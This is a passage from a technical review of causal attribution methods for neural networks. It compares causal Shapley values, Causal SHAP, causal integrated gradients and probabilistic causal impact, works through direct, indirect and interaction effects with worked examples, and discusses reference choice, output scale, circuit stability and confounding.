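| Lung cancer | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Proteins | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 0.22 |

Their method has the lowest average error on all four datasets, but its lung cancer figure of 0.54 has a standard deviation of 0.33, so it isn't meaningfully better than 0.56. Nobody knows the true graph for the car data, so Reddy and colleagues drew one from domain knowledge and checked its arrows by asking the language model GPT-3.5. They then built this graph into the network and also used it to compute the "true" effects.

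The comparison with causal Shapley values is also unfair. Reddy and colleagues show in their appendix that a causal Shapley value isn't the same quantity as a total causal effect. In the bike example, it would differ from the total effect by 0.4 for both features even if every estimate were perfect.

Accuracy on the indirect effects alone is a more relevant test, but it could be checked only on the synthetic data. The method's average error there was 1.67, against 1.72 for causal Shapley values. Causal Shapley values did slightly better on a second measure, the Fréchet distance between the true and estimated effect curves, at 2.80 against 2.86. So the method has no clear advantage on the effects it was designed to capture.

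The errors for one synthetic feature, W, are also odd. W affects the output only through other features, so its true indirect effect equals its true total effect. Yet the reported error is 3.09 for the indirect effect and 0.04 for the total effect. Perhaps the two tests used different scales. Otherwise, the network must have learned the total effect accurately but split it incorrectly, giving W a large direct effect that cancels the error in the indirect one.

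The added connections seem to help, since the error in W's total effect rises from 0.04 to 0.08 without the ones leaving W. Accuracy on the two classification datasets stays within 0.1 points of an ordinary network's. On the car data, though, the prediction error rises from 0.008 to 0.013, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no significant difference.

### Learning the graph from data

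Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, want to avoid asking an expert for a graph. SHAP is the most widely used family of Shapley-based tools, and their version has four steps:

1. The PC algorithm infers a graph from statistical independence between the variables, assuming that no hidden variables influence them. Any error in this graph carries over to the scores.
2. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each arrow by regression. Multiplying the strengths along every path from feature i to the target, and adding up the paths, gives the feature's total effect W_i.
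3. The method computes Shapley values much as Heskes and colleagues do, filling in unknown features from linear regressions on their causes, with normally distributed noise.
4. It multiplies each value by |W_i| / Σ|W_j| and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average.

If rentals really depend only on temperature, with a coefficient of 1, the total effects in the bike example are 0.8 for the season and 1 for the temperature. The fourth step then changes the scores from 0.4 and 0.6 to about 0.35 and 0.65. The third step has already counted the season's indirect effect, so it is unclear why the fourth should also weight the score by the total effect.

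A more serious problem with the weighting is that W_i, the feature's effect on the real target, is estimated from data and doesn't depend on which features the model uses. A feature with no causal path to the target scores exactly zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. This is the reverse of the complaint about causal Shapley values.

Ng and colleagues' first synthetic benchmark contains such a case. Smoking and stress cause lung cancer, and they also cause people to drink coffee, which has no effect on cancer. Kernel SHAP, a common version that assumes independent features, gives coffee a score of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gives it 0. Ng and colleagues treat the first score as a mistake, but it suggests that the model uses coffee, because Kernel SHAP estimates marginal Shapley values, which are zero for any input that doesn't affect the model's output. A designer looking for spurious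 cues would want to know that the model uses coffee, and couldn't learn it from Causal SHAP's score.

Their measure of accuracy has the same bias, because its ground truth is SHAP scores computed on a reduced set of features that excludes coffee. Causal SHAP gives smoking 5.35 against a ground truth of 5.22, and stress 0.26 against 0.25, which is much closer overall than the five other methods. The reported RMSE of 0.0167 is the sum of the squared errors, and the correct RMSE is about 0.09. The same mistake appears for four of the other five methods, and the fifth method's figure matches neither formula. Causal SHAP still ranks first after the correction.

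In the second benchmark, diet and sleep affect heart disease only through body mass index. Causal SHAP gives sleep a score of 2.24 (the true value is 3.64) and diet a score of 0.24 (the true value is 0.55). Ng and colleagues leave body mass index out of the comparison because its true score is hard to interpret, so the benchmark can't show whether the method divides credit properly between a mediator and its causes.

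For real data they use the insertion test, which gives a model its features one by one, starting with those an attribution method ranks highest, and measures how well the model predicts. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier separates two groups (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Each figure is an average over five runs, with its standard deviation.

| Method | Irritable bowel syndrome | Colorectal cancer |
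|---|---|---|
| Causal SHAP | 0.8594 ± 0.0227 | 0.6271 ± 0.0190 |
| On-manifold SHAP | 0.8589 ± 0.0244 | 0.6243 ± 0.0132 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.8548 ± 0.0284 | 0.6263 ± 0.0149 |

Causal SHAP leads the runner-up by less than 0.001 on both datasets, a small fraction of the variation between runs. On-manifold SHAP, a conditional method that uses no causal graph, does slightly better on the two other measures for irritable bowel syndrome. The insertion test rewards features that help a model predict, whether or not they are causes, so it is a poor test of the causal part of the method. These tests used a random forest, not a neural network.

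Ng and colleagues claim that their scores keep an important property of SHAP: if a feature contributes more to one model than to another, its score shouldn't be lower in the first. Their proof covers the scores before the final rescaling, and it is harder to extend to the final scores than they say, because the rescaling factor depends on the other features. Suppose two features have causal weights of 0.1 and 0.9 and each contributes 1 to the prediction. The first feature's final score is 0.2. If the second feature's contribution rises to 5, the first feature's score falls to 0.13, although its own contribution hasn't changed.

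### From a few features to thousands

Exact Shapley values require a calculation for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using gradients. It builds on integrated gradients, a method that moves the input in small steps along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. At each step, integrated gradients multiplies the change in each feature by the output's sensitivity to that feature. The feature's score is the sum of these products over all steps, and it counts only direct effects.

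The causal version, CIG, writes each feature as a prediction from its causes plus a remainder:

x_i = s_i(causes of x_i) + h_i

Here s_i is a small model trained on the data, and h_i is whatever it leaves unexplained. Each step along the line then has two parts:

direct effect of i = (∂f/∂x_i) · (change in h_i)

indirect effect of i through j = (∂f/∂x_j) · (∂s_j/∂x_i) · (change in x_i)

and the score adds these up over all steps and over every feature j that i affects. In the bike example, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises the temperature by 1, of which the season explains 0.8. CIG therefore gives the season 0.8 and the temperature 0.2, the same as the asymmetric causal scores. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that their method concentrates credit on root causes and may give too little to the features in between.

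Integrated gradients satisfies an axiom that any feature the model doesn't use gets a score of zero, and CIG deliberately violates it. The CIG paper describes the method as true to the data, not to the model, and says it isn't meant for debugging. CIG needs a graph without cycles, and an unobserved common cause distorts the scores because its influence ends up in the remainder h_i.

Michiels and colleagues tested CIG in three settings. The first used synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 features, a known causal model and a linear predictor. They ranked the features by the true effect of intervening on each one and compared this ranking with each method's attribution scores. For features without causes, CIG's ranking was almost perfectly correlated with the true one. Causal Shapley values were close behind, and conditional SHAP and ordinary integrated gradients were well below. CIG also had the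 highest correlation across all features.

CIG cut the running time from hours to minutes. The theoretical comparison overstates its advantage, though, because it compares the quadratic growth of CIG's computation with the exponential growth of exact Shapley values. The sampled version of Shapley values that was actually run also grows quadratically. CIG is faster because it needs fewer evaluations and because its computation grows only linearly when each feature has few causes.

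This test gave both causal methods the true equations linking the features, so it measures how well they use a correct graph. An effect is also easiest to split when the predictor is linear, because a linear predictor has no interactions.

The second test used simulated gene expression in single cells. A neural network predicted how far each cell had developed, and the researchers checked whether the attribution scores picked out the transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) that drive the simulation. CIG recovered them better than any other method, and its top ten genes were close to the best possible selection. The version of CIG that also followed indirect effects through two steps did best. Causal Shapley values were too slow to include.

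The third test used real blood cells, some of them exposed to interferon-β, a protein that triggers an immune response. A network used 6,941 genes to predict which cells had been exposed. The researchers took an approximate graph from OmniPath, a database of known interactions between genes and proteins. They used a separate tool, SCENIC, to identify the transcription factors that responded to the treatment, then checked whether each method ranked these factors highly. CIG's enrichment score for these factors was two to three times as high as those of integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks.

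However, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP were better at finding the genes whose activity differed most between treated and untreated cells. Michiels and colleagues explain that the regulators at the top of the hierarchy rarely change much. This seems plausible, but it also means each method did best on the kind of gene it tends to score highly. CIG moves credit up the graph, and two of the three tests measure how well a method finds genes near the top. The researchers did check that CIG's scores vary with the state of each cell, so the scores don't simply reflect a gene's position in the graph.

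### Whether a mediator should outrank its cause

Others think causal Shapley values don't go far enough. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, test them on a chain in which a signal X affects a mediator M, which affects an outcome Y. They use the name "Causal SHAP" for Heskes and colleagues' method, not Ng and colleagues'. Their own method, probabilistic causal impact (PCI), estimates how likely the outcome was to stay the same with a feature at its actual value, and how likely it was to change with a different value. It makes these estimates while holding some of the other variables, called witnesses, at their actual values, and it averages over many choices of witnesses.

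| Requirement | Plain SHAP | Causal Shapley | PCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| X gets credit for Y | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| M gets credit for Y | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| X gets credit for M | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Y gets no credit for X | No | Yes | Yes |
| Y gets no credit for M | No | No | Yes |
| M gets no credit for X | No | No | Yes |
| M outranks X as a cause of Y | No | No | Yes |

The three requirements about backward credit concern cases where a model predicts a cause from its effects. Causal Shapley values fail two of them, probably because they explain a predictor. The best predictor of M from X and Y uses Y, so changing Y changes the prediction, even though Y doesn't cause M. The best predictor of X from M and Y can ignore Y once it has M, which would explain why causal Shapley values meet the remaining requirement. These failures matter to someone looking for the causes of an event, but the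 scores are right for someone who wants to know what a network uses.

The last requirement is more debatable. Causal Shapley values don't always rank the mediator below its cause. In the bike example the temperature gets 0.6 and the season 0.4, but on a day when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 the scores become 0.2 and 0.8. PCI puts the mediator first in every case, and its witnesses widen the gap between the two scores from 0.034 to 0.133. CIG would fail this requirement in the bike example, yet a biologist looking for the regulator at the start of a chain needs the ranking that Urbaniak and colleagues count as an error. Their claim that SHAP-based scores collapse direct and indirect contributions into one number also overlooks the split that Heskes and colleagues derived.

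A second example is better evidence for using witnesses. A bank normally checks credit only for men, and it rejects Alice, a woman with bad credit. Plain SHAP assigns 0.174 of the responsibility to her credit and 0.107 to her gender, although the bank probably never looked at her credit. Causal Shapley values are the same, because neither feature affects the other. PCI gives 0.240 to credit and 0.210 to gender without witnesses, but 0.199 and 0.263 with them. The difference comes from holding fixed the fact that Alice didn't fail a credit check, which is a step in the bank's decision and not one of the two input features.

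PCI needs much more information than causal Shapley values do. A user of causal Shapley values can start from data and a partial causal order, but PCI requires a complete probabilistic model that can simulate what would have happened to a particular person under different conditions.

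## Whether the split is unique and stable

All the methods so far weight a feature by some part of its total effect, so they depend on how that effect is divided. There is only one division if the direct and indirect influences are additive, but if they interact, the same network has two equally valid divisions, which can rank the two paths differently in importance.

### Two divisions of one total

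Take the additive model from the start, Y = x + 2m, and add a term that contains both variables:

Y = x + 2m + 3xm

The mediator is still M = x, and x still goes from 0 to 1. Y is 0 at the reference values, 1 when only x changes, 2 when only the mediator changes and 6 when both change.

| Effect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| TE | 6 − 0 | 6 |
| NDE | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| TIE | 6 − 1 | 5 |
| NIE | 2 − 0 | 2 |
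| TDE | 6 − 2 | 4 |

The total effect equals NDE + TIE, or 1 + 5, which gives the mediator five sixths of it. It also equals TDE + NIE, or 4 + 2, which gives the direct path two thirds. Both sums are correct. They differ because 3 of the 6 units appear only when x and m change together:

INT = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x)) + Y(x*, M(x*))

In the example, this interaction is 6 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 3. In general, TE = NDE + NIE + INT. The TIE is the NIE plus the interaction, and the TDE is the NDE plus the interaction.

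CF-VQA keeps the TIE and the scene graph method keeps the TDE, so each counts the interaction as part of the path its designers prefer. This is often reasonable. Naming the color of the bananas takes both the question and the image, so a designer would want to keep what the two contribute jointly. But a designer can also use the same four numbers to credit 83% of the effect to the mediator or 67% to the direct path, depending on which they favor.

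Even with unlimited data and no measurement error, the NDE would still be 1 and the TDE would still be 4.

### The effect of going back

Pearl's identity for the total effect holds with or without interaction. To derive it, subtract and add Y(x, M(x*)) in the definition of the total effect:

TE = [Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*))] − [Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x, M(x))]

The first bracket is the NDE of going from x* to x. The second is the NIE of going back from x to x*: X stays at x, where the return journey starts, and only the mediator moves to its value under x*. So

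TE = NDE (from x* to x) − NIE (from x to x*)

In the example, the reverse NIE is 1 − 6 = −5, and subtracting it from the direct effect gives the total effect, 1 − (−5) = 6. Switching the mediator on while x is off raises Y by 2, but switching it off while x is on lowers Y by 5. Without interaction, the two changes would be equal and opposite, so subtracting the reverse NIE would be the same as adding the forward one.

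### Reporting the interaction separately

*Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* explains that older methods of mediation analysis, such as multiplying the coefficients along a path, assume that the treatment and the mediator don't interact. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed a four-way decomposition that drops this assumption and includes the interaction in its results. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas. The analyst picks a fixed level m* of the mediator and computes four components, which always add up to the total effect. The table shows the components for the example with two choices of m*.

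| Component | Formula | m* = 0 | m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y(x, m*) − Y(x*, m*) | 1 | 4 |
| Reference interaction | NDE − controlled direct effect | 0 | −3 |
| Mediated interaction | INT | 3 | 3 |
| Pure indirect effect | NIE | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 6 |

*The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* applies the method to smoking, which may cause strokes partly by widening small veins. The controlled direct effect is the part that involves neither mediation nor interaction. The reference interaction comes from smoking combined with the vein width a person would have anyway, and the mediated interaction from smoking combined with the widening that smoking itself causes. The pure indirect effect is the harm that this widening would do even in a nonsmoker. (The study's "natural indirect effect" combines the last two components, which makes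 it the TIE.)

Only the first two components depend on m*, and their sum is the NDE. Merging them gives a three-way decomposition into NDE, NIE and mediated interaction, which are 1, 2 and 3 respectively in the example. This version suits neural networks better because it doesn't require choosing m*.

When the treatment and the mediator are both either 0 or 1, the mediated interaction has a simpler form, which *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* gives:

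(Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀) · (M₁ − M₀)

The first subscript of Y is the treatment and the second is the mediator, while M₁ and M₀ are the mediator's values with and without treatment. The product is zero if the treatment and mediator don't interact or if the treatment doesn't change the mediator.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, object that analysts often treat mediated interaction as a nuisance. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, then Y = xm and M = x. The NDE and the NIE are both 0, but the total effect is 1, all of it mediated interaction. A designer who looked only at the NDE and the NIE would give no weight to a feature that determines the output.

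The decomposition doesn't determine which path should include the interaction. Suppose the direct path is the suspected shortcut in the first example. It makes sense to subtract the NDE, which leaves 5, if the designer wants to keep what x contributes in combination with the mediator. If x should have no influence of its own, even in combination, it makes sense to subtract the TDE, which leaves 2.

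### Whether independence makes the effects add up

In an appendix to *CausalPrune*, Zheng and colleagues assume cross-world independence to derive their claim that a token's NDE and NIE add up to its total effect. Cross-world independence means that, given the text tokens, the output for a treatment x and a mediator value m is statistically independent of the mediator's value under any other treatment. If it holds and there is no confounding, epidemiologists can estimate the average of Y(x, M(x*)) from separate groups of treated and untreated people.

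The interaction example is a counterexample to the derivation. M(0) is always 0 and M(1) is always 1, and a constant is independent of everything, so cross-world independence holds. But NDE + NIE = 3, while TE = 6. Adding independent zero-mean noise to M and Y preserves the independence and doesn't change the difference between NDE + NIE and TE.

The sum requires the average interaction to be zero. This is guaranteed if Y is additive, meaning that Y = a(x) + b(m) for some functions a and b, which can be nonlinear.

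CausalPrune works on transformers, which are unlikely to satisfy the condition. Their attention layers multiply a weight that depends on one token by a vector that comes from another, much as the term 3xm multiplies x by m. Zheng and colleagues do assume weak interactions elsewhere in the appendix, but these are interactions among tokens, and they use the assumption to relate their score to Shapley values. The mistake has little effect on the pruning itself, since the algorithm never computes the NDE and the NIE separately.

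### The choice of reference

The effects also depend on x*. Suppose again that Y = x + 2m + 3xm and M = x, and that the output to be explained is the one for x = 1. In the data, x is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The designer could set x* to a blank (0), the mean (0.5), random draws from the data or a learned constant. A learned constant can fall outside the range of the data, so suppose it is −1.

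| Reference | TE | NDE | TIE | NIE | TDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean, 0.5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Random draws, averaged | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Learned constant, −1 | 6 | −4 | 10 | −2 | 8 |

The blank and the learned constant give the same total effect, but the NDE is 1 with the blank and −4 with the constant. When the mediator is at −1, the term 3xm becomes −3x and outweighs the positive contribution of x. The mean and the random draws give different total effects because the output for an average input isn't the average output. Real methods have the same problem. CF-VQA, for example, loses accuracy with other constants.

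A reference far outside the data can also exaggerate an effect. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*. A variational autoencoder compresses each input into a few numbers, called latent dimensions, and reconstructs the input from them. An earlier method measured each dimension's influence by moving it from −3 to 3. If a dimension normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, this range extends 30 standard deviations in each direction. Roy and colleagues show that, for a roughly linear decoder, this makes the influence look ten times as large as it would over three standard deviations in each direction. They therefore scale the range to each dimension's usual variation.

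No reference is right for every purpose, so the reference should be an input that the designer has a reason to compare with. A blank image may suit someone asking what the picture adds, and a typical customer may suit a bank that has to explain why it rejected an unusual customer.

### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

An interaction can appear or disappear when the designer measures the output on another scale. Networks usually compute a raw score, the logit, and convert it to a probability. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier computes

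logit = −5 + 2x + 3m

with M = x, and x goes from 0 to 1. The four logits are −5, −3, −2 and 0, and the corresponding probabilities are about 0.01, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.50. The table gives the effects on three scales, with rounded values.

| Output scale | TE | NDE | TIE | NIE | TDE | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
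| Log-probability | 4.31 | 1.96 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.43 | −0.52 |

The model is additive on the logit scale, and the direct path accounts for 40% of the effect by either division. On the probability scale, the direct path accounts for 8% of the effect by the NDE and 77% by the TDE. The interaction is zero for logits, positive for probabilities and negative for log-probabilities, although the network is the same in every row.

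The scale can also change which answer a correction selects. Suppose a network gives each answer its own yes-or-no probability. Adding the image to the input raises the probability of "green" from 0.50 to 0.80 and that of "teal" from 0.01 to 0.10. Subtracting probabilities gives green a gain of 0.30 and teal a gain of 0.09, so the correction selects green. On the logit scale, the gains are 1.39 and 2.40, so it selects teal.

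A bank that approves loans above a certain probability has reason to measure effects on that probability, while a designer studying how the last layer combines its evidence might use logits instead. Two effects are comparable only if they are measured on the same scale.

### How much the scores vary

Variation in measured scores is a separate problem from the choice of definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) provides the most detailed test. It studies circuits, small sets of connections inside a language model that account for a particular behavior. To find a circuit, researchers score each connection by its effect on the output, average the scores over many prompts and keep the connections with the highest averages.

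The score of a connection e is

S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x_corr)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

where x is the original prompt, x_corr is a corrupted version of it, and M_e is the signal that passes through the connection. A corrupted prompt might have a plural noun in place of a singular one. With x_corr as the reference, this score is the TIE with its sign reversed. Méloux and colleagues call it an NIE, which is correct for the change from x to x_corr. They note that earlier tools usually work in the other direction, restoring the original signal in a run on the corrupted prompt, which gives the forward NIE. As in the example with 2 and 5, the two conventions can disagree about a connection's importance whenever there is interaction.

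Méloux and colleagues used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of the Llama model trained to follow instructions. The tasks were to complete a sentence with the right name, to make a verb agree with its noun and to name a year later than one in the prompt. They computed exact scores for GPT-2 small on two of the tasks, and the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a fast approximation based on gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

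They then drew 100 bootstrap samples, datasets of the same size as the original made by sampling from it at random with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common. The average was 0.56, which for two circuits of 100 connections means about 72 in common. The average was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

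Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did, which is odd. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the verb task had no paraphrases, but the gap widens on the other two tasks alone, where the bootstrap average falls to 0.43. On the name task, the circuits from the bootstrap samples also gave a different answer from the full Llama models on 66% to 69% of prompts, compared with 15% to 22% for the circuits from new or paraphrased data. This suggests that the runs differed in more than the sampling.

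Some circuits are also so small that the index exaggerates the differences. In a test of different settings, the circuits for the instruction-trained Llama on the name task had only 3 to 12 connections. Replacing one connection in a circuit of six lowers the index from 1 to 0.71.

Changing the method while keeping the data fixed also had a large effect. For the year task in the same model, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10, with only 3 connections in common. The two circuits reproduced the full model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 19% and 20%, so more than one circuit can perform well on the same task.

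Méloux and colleagues also varied the reference by adding random noise of different strengths to the prompt's internal representation. The selected connections changed with the strength of the noise, and the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of around 0.2.

In the broadest test, varying several choices at once produced 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit. Only four appeared in more than 80% of the circuits according to the paper's table of frequencies, although its text gives the number as seven. The model may therefore have a small core of stable connections, while the others depend on the method used.

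### From connections to input features

These results carry over only partly to input features. When an effect differs from one prompt to the next, the difference may be real rather than a measurement error, as in the interaction example, where the effect of x depends on m. CF-VQA computes its correction separately for each question and image, so the effect doesn't have to be the same across them.

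Averages over many inputs have sampling error, but it can be small. If the standard deviation of a feature's effect is half its mean, the average over 100 independent inputs has a standard error of 5% of the mean, which is accurate enough to separate features whose effects differ by a factor of two. Circuits are less stable because the method has to choose a few connections from tens of thousands, many with nearly equal scores, so a small change can move one above the cutoff and another below it. Methods that select among many inputs, such as genes or visual tokens, have the same problem, but a bank with two input features doesn't.

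The findings about approximations are the most relevant to CausalPrune. Like GradScore, edge attribution patching relies on a gradient, which it multiplies by a change in an internal signal. The extra variation that Méloux and colleagues found may therefore also affect GradScore.

### Whether a zero count shows additivity

Roy and colleagues tried to detect interactions from the mediation effects themselves. They trained five kinds of variational autoencoder on four tables of data and one set of simple images, with three random seeds each, for a total of 75 networks. For every group of input features, they measured how far a change in that group moved the latent dimensions. They called this distance the total effect, TE. Then they repeated the change with one layer frozen at its original values and measured the remaining effect, RE. The mediation ratio is

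MR = (TE − RE) / TE

They looked for ratios below 0 or above 1 and treated any such ratio as a sign of nonlinear interaction. None of the 75 networks had one, so they initially concluded that the encoders, the parts that compress the input, behaved linearly enough for the mediation split to be exact.

The result occurs because the encoders' layers form a single chain, so freezing any layer blocks the whole signal. RE is then 0 and the ratio is 1, however nonlinear the layers are. Later in the paper, Roy and colleagues attribute the zero count to this sequential architecture and recommend testing encoders with several paths.

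A network with several paths could fail the test, but a zero count still wouldn't show that the effects are additive. In Y = x + 2m + 3xm, if x and m both go from 0 to 1, the total effect is 6 and the effect with the mediator m frozen at 0 is 1. The ratio is (6 − 1)/6 = 5/6, which is between 0 and 1 even though half the total effect is interaction.

The test can also give a false alarm on a linear model. Let Y = 2x − m and M = x. The total effect is 1, but freezing the mediator raises it to 2, so the ratio is −1. Roy and colleagues write that a linear model always gives ratios between 0 and 1, but this isn't guaranteed when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Since RE is a distance, it can't be negative, so no network can produce a ratio above 1.

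Computing INT for each input is a better test and takes at most four runs of the network. But an INT of zero for one input doesn't prove that the whole network is additive. For example, if the four logits are −3, −1, 1 and 3, the interaction in probabilities is exactly zero because the curve from logits to probabilities is symmetric. With other starting points, the same network would show an interaction.

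### Checks before using a weight

A careful user would start with the four values of Y and subtract them to get all four direct and indirect effects and the interaction. If the interaction is small compared with the total effect for nearly every input, choosing the NDE or the TDE makes little difference. If it is large, the user would also report it separately and explain which path's effect includes it. The user would look at the interaction on individual inputs as well as its average, since an interaction of 3 on one input and −3 on another would cancel.

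The next step is to repeat the calculation, on the scale that matters for the decision, with several plausible references, such as a blank, the mean and a sample of real inputs. Méloux and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for circuits. If a feature's effect changes sign or its rank changes a lot, the user needs a task-based reason for preferring one reference.

Bootstrap samples of the inputs can then provide an interval for each average effect. In each sample, the user has to re-estimate any quantity that the method estimates from data, such as a mean reference or an equation linking education to income, or the interval will be too narrow. If the method selects features, the user can also check how often it selects each one. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index over at least 100 samples is above 0.8.

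The user should train the network several times from different random seeds. Méloux and colleagues didn't do this because they studied models that others had already trained. Comparing the runs is easier for input features than for internal components, because an input such as education is the same in every run, while a connection or latent dimension in one run may have no counterpart in the next.

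Roy and colleagues' results suggest that some measures vary much more than others across seeds. For one type of autoencoder trained on images, the average influence of a latent dimension had a standard deviation of about 5% of its mean. For modularity, which measures how far different groups of features affect different dimensions, the standard deviation was about 41% of the mean. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that three seeds are too few to estimate either percentage precisely. If education has a positive direct effect in some training runs and a negative one in others, the average is a poor guide to any single network, and the bank should measure the effect in the network it plans to use.

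## Whether the assumed causal graph holds

A bank can measure an effect in its own network precisely and still get the weight of education wrong, because part of that weight depends on how education affects income among its applicants. If the mediator is a feature of the world, like income, the bank has to estimate Y(x, M(x*)) from data, which takes several assumptions. The bank can compute this quantity exactly if the mediator is a layer of the network, but in normal use the network may never combine the input x with the value that layer takes under x*.

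### Estimating a state that nobody is in

Since no patient can be in the state Y(x, M(x*)), epidemiologists estimate its average by combining two groups. Treated patients show how recovery depends on aspirin in people on the drug, and untreated patients show how much aspirin people take without it. The mediation formula combines the two:

average of Y(x, M(x*)) = Σ E[Y | X = x, M = m] · P(M = m | X = x*)

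where the sum runs over all values of m. Suppose a trial gives these made-up results.

| Group | Share taking aspirin | Recovery without aspirin | Recovery with aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Drug | 70% | 50% | 80% |

The mixed recovery rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%. The ordinary rates are 32% without the drug and 71% with it. The total effect is therefore 39 points, of which the NDE is 24 and the TIE is 15. Swapping the groups gives 37% for Y(x*, M(x)), so the NIE is 5 points.

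These figures are right only if no unmeasured factor confounds the relation between drug and aspirin, drug and recovery, or aspirin and recovery. Randomizing the drug removes the factors that influence who gets it, but patients still choose how much aspirin to take. If the sickest patients take the most, aspirin will look less effective than it is. *Disentangled Representation for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where women tended to apply to more competitive disciplines. An applicant's economic status may affect both the choice of discipline and the chance of admission. Without data on economic status, nobody can separate the direct effect of gender from its effect through the choice of discipline.

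An analyst can adjust for a measured confounder, unless the treatment affects it. Suppose the drug causes stomach pain, which leads patients to take less aspirin and also slows their recovery. The pain confounds the relation between aspirin and recovery if the analyst ignores it, but holding it fixed removes part of the drug's effect. Pearl's conditions, which Xu and colleagues restate, therefore exclude variables that the treatment affects from the set used to adjust the relation between mediator and outcome.

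The formula also needs cross-world independence, which is harder to defend because an ordinary trial can't test it. For example, half of all patients might recover on the drug only without aspirin, and the other half only with it, while nobody recovers without the drug. Treated patients take aspirin at random, and half of untreated patients take it. If the untreated patients who take aspirin are exactly those who need it for the drug to work, everybody would recover in the mixed state, and the NDE is 100 points. If they are instead the patients in whom aspirin blocks the drug, nobody would recover in that state, and the NDE is zero. Any trial that observes each patient once gives the same results in both cases, so the formula gives 50 points in both.

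### What changes in a trained network

None of these assumptions is needed when the mediator is an internal layer, because an engineer can copy M(x*) from one run of the network into another. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) prove in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* that there is no hidden confounding between mediators and output in a network whose last stage depends only on the mediators and independent noise. They add that the result covers effects inside the network, not the effects of the things the network observes.

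Confounding can return when researchers estimate an effect from a collection of prompts instead of setting the layer themselves. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues studied which layers of two language models are responsible for toxic replies (*Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, 2024). Some topics, such as politics, attract more toxic language, so a layer that responds to politics could look responsible for toxicity. The researchers sorted the prompts into three topic clusters and adjusted for these by weighting, after which they found responsibility spread over more layers.

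This evidence is weak. The clusters differed little in toxicity (for one model, between 6.6% and 8.7% of replies were toxic), and Fotouhi and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. Weighting also requires that different prompts could have produced the same activations, which is doubtful because the prompt determines the activations. The researchers compressed the activations to 25 dimensions to make such overlap more likely.

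If the mediator is another input feature, the network gives one half of the mediation formula. The bank can run its network on any combination of education and income, so it has to estimate only how income would be distributed at each level of education. Hidden factors can affect the score only through the inputs, so confounding of income and score is no longer a concern, though confounding of education and income still is.

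The bank doesn't need cross-world independence either, as long as income is the only input that education affects. If education also affects job role and the bank wants the effect through income alone, it has to know how a person's income without a degree is related to the same person's job role with a degree, and no data show that.

### Mixed states that normal use never produces

A network gives an output for any internal state an engineer puts into it, including states that no real input would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a geometric example to show how such states arise. Suppose two numbers describe a layer's state, and every natural state lies within a circle of radius r. One input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first number of one with the second number of the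 other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from its center. The mixed state in Y(x, M(x*)) also combines a part from x with a part from x*. Grant, Han and colleagues measured shifts away from natural states in three common intervention methods, though they note that a shift alone doesn't make a method's results wrong.

The shift is harmless for many purposes if later layers don't respond to it, but it can mislead if it activates a unit that natural inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three hidden units, in which a sum above zero means class A. Their intervention adds the average difference between the classes to an input from class B.

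| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

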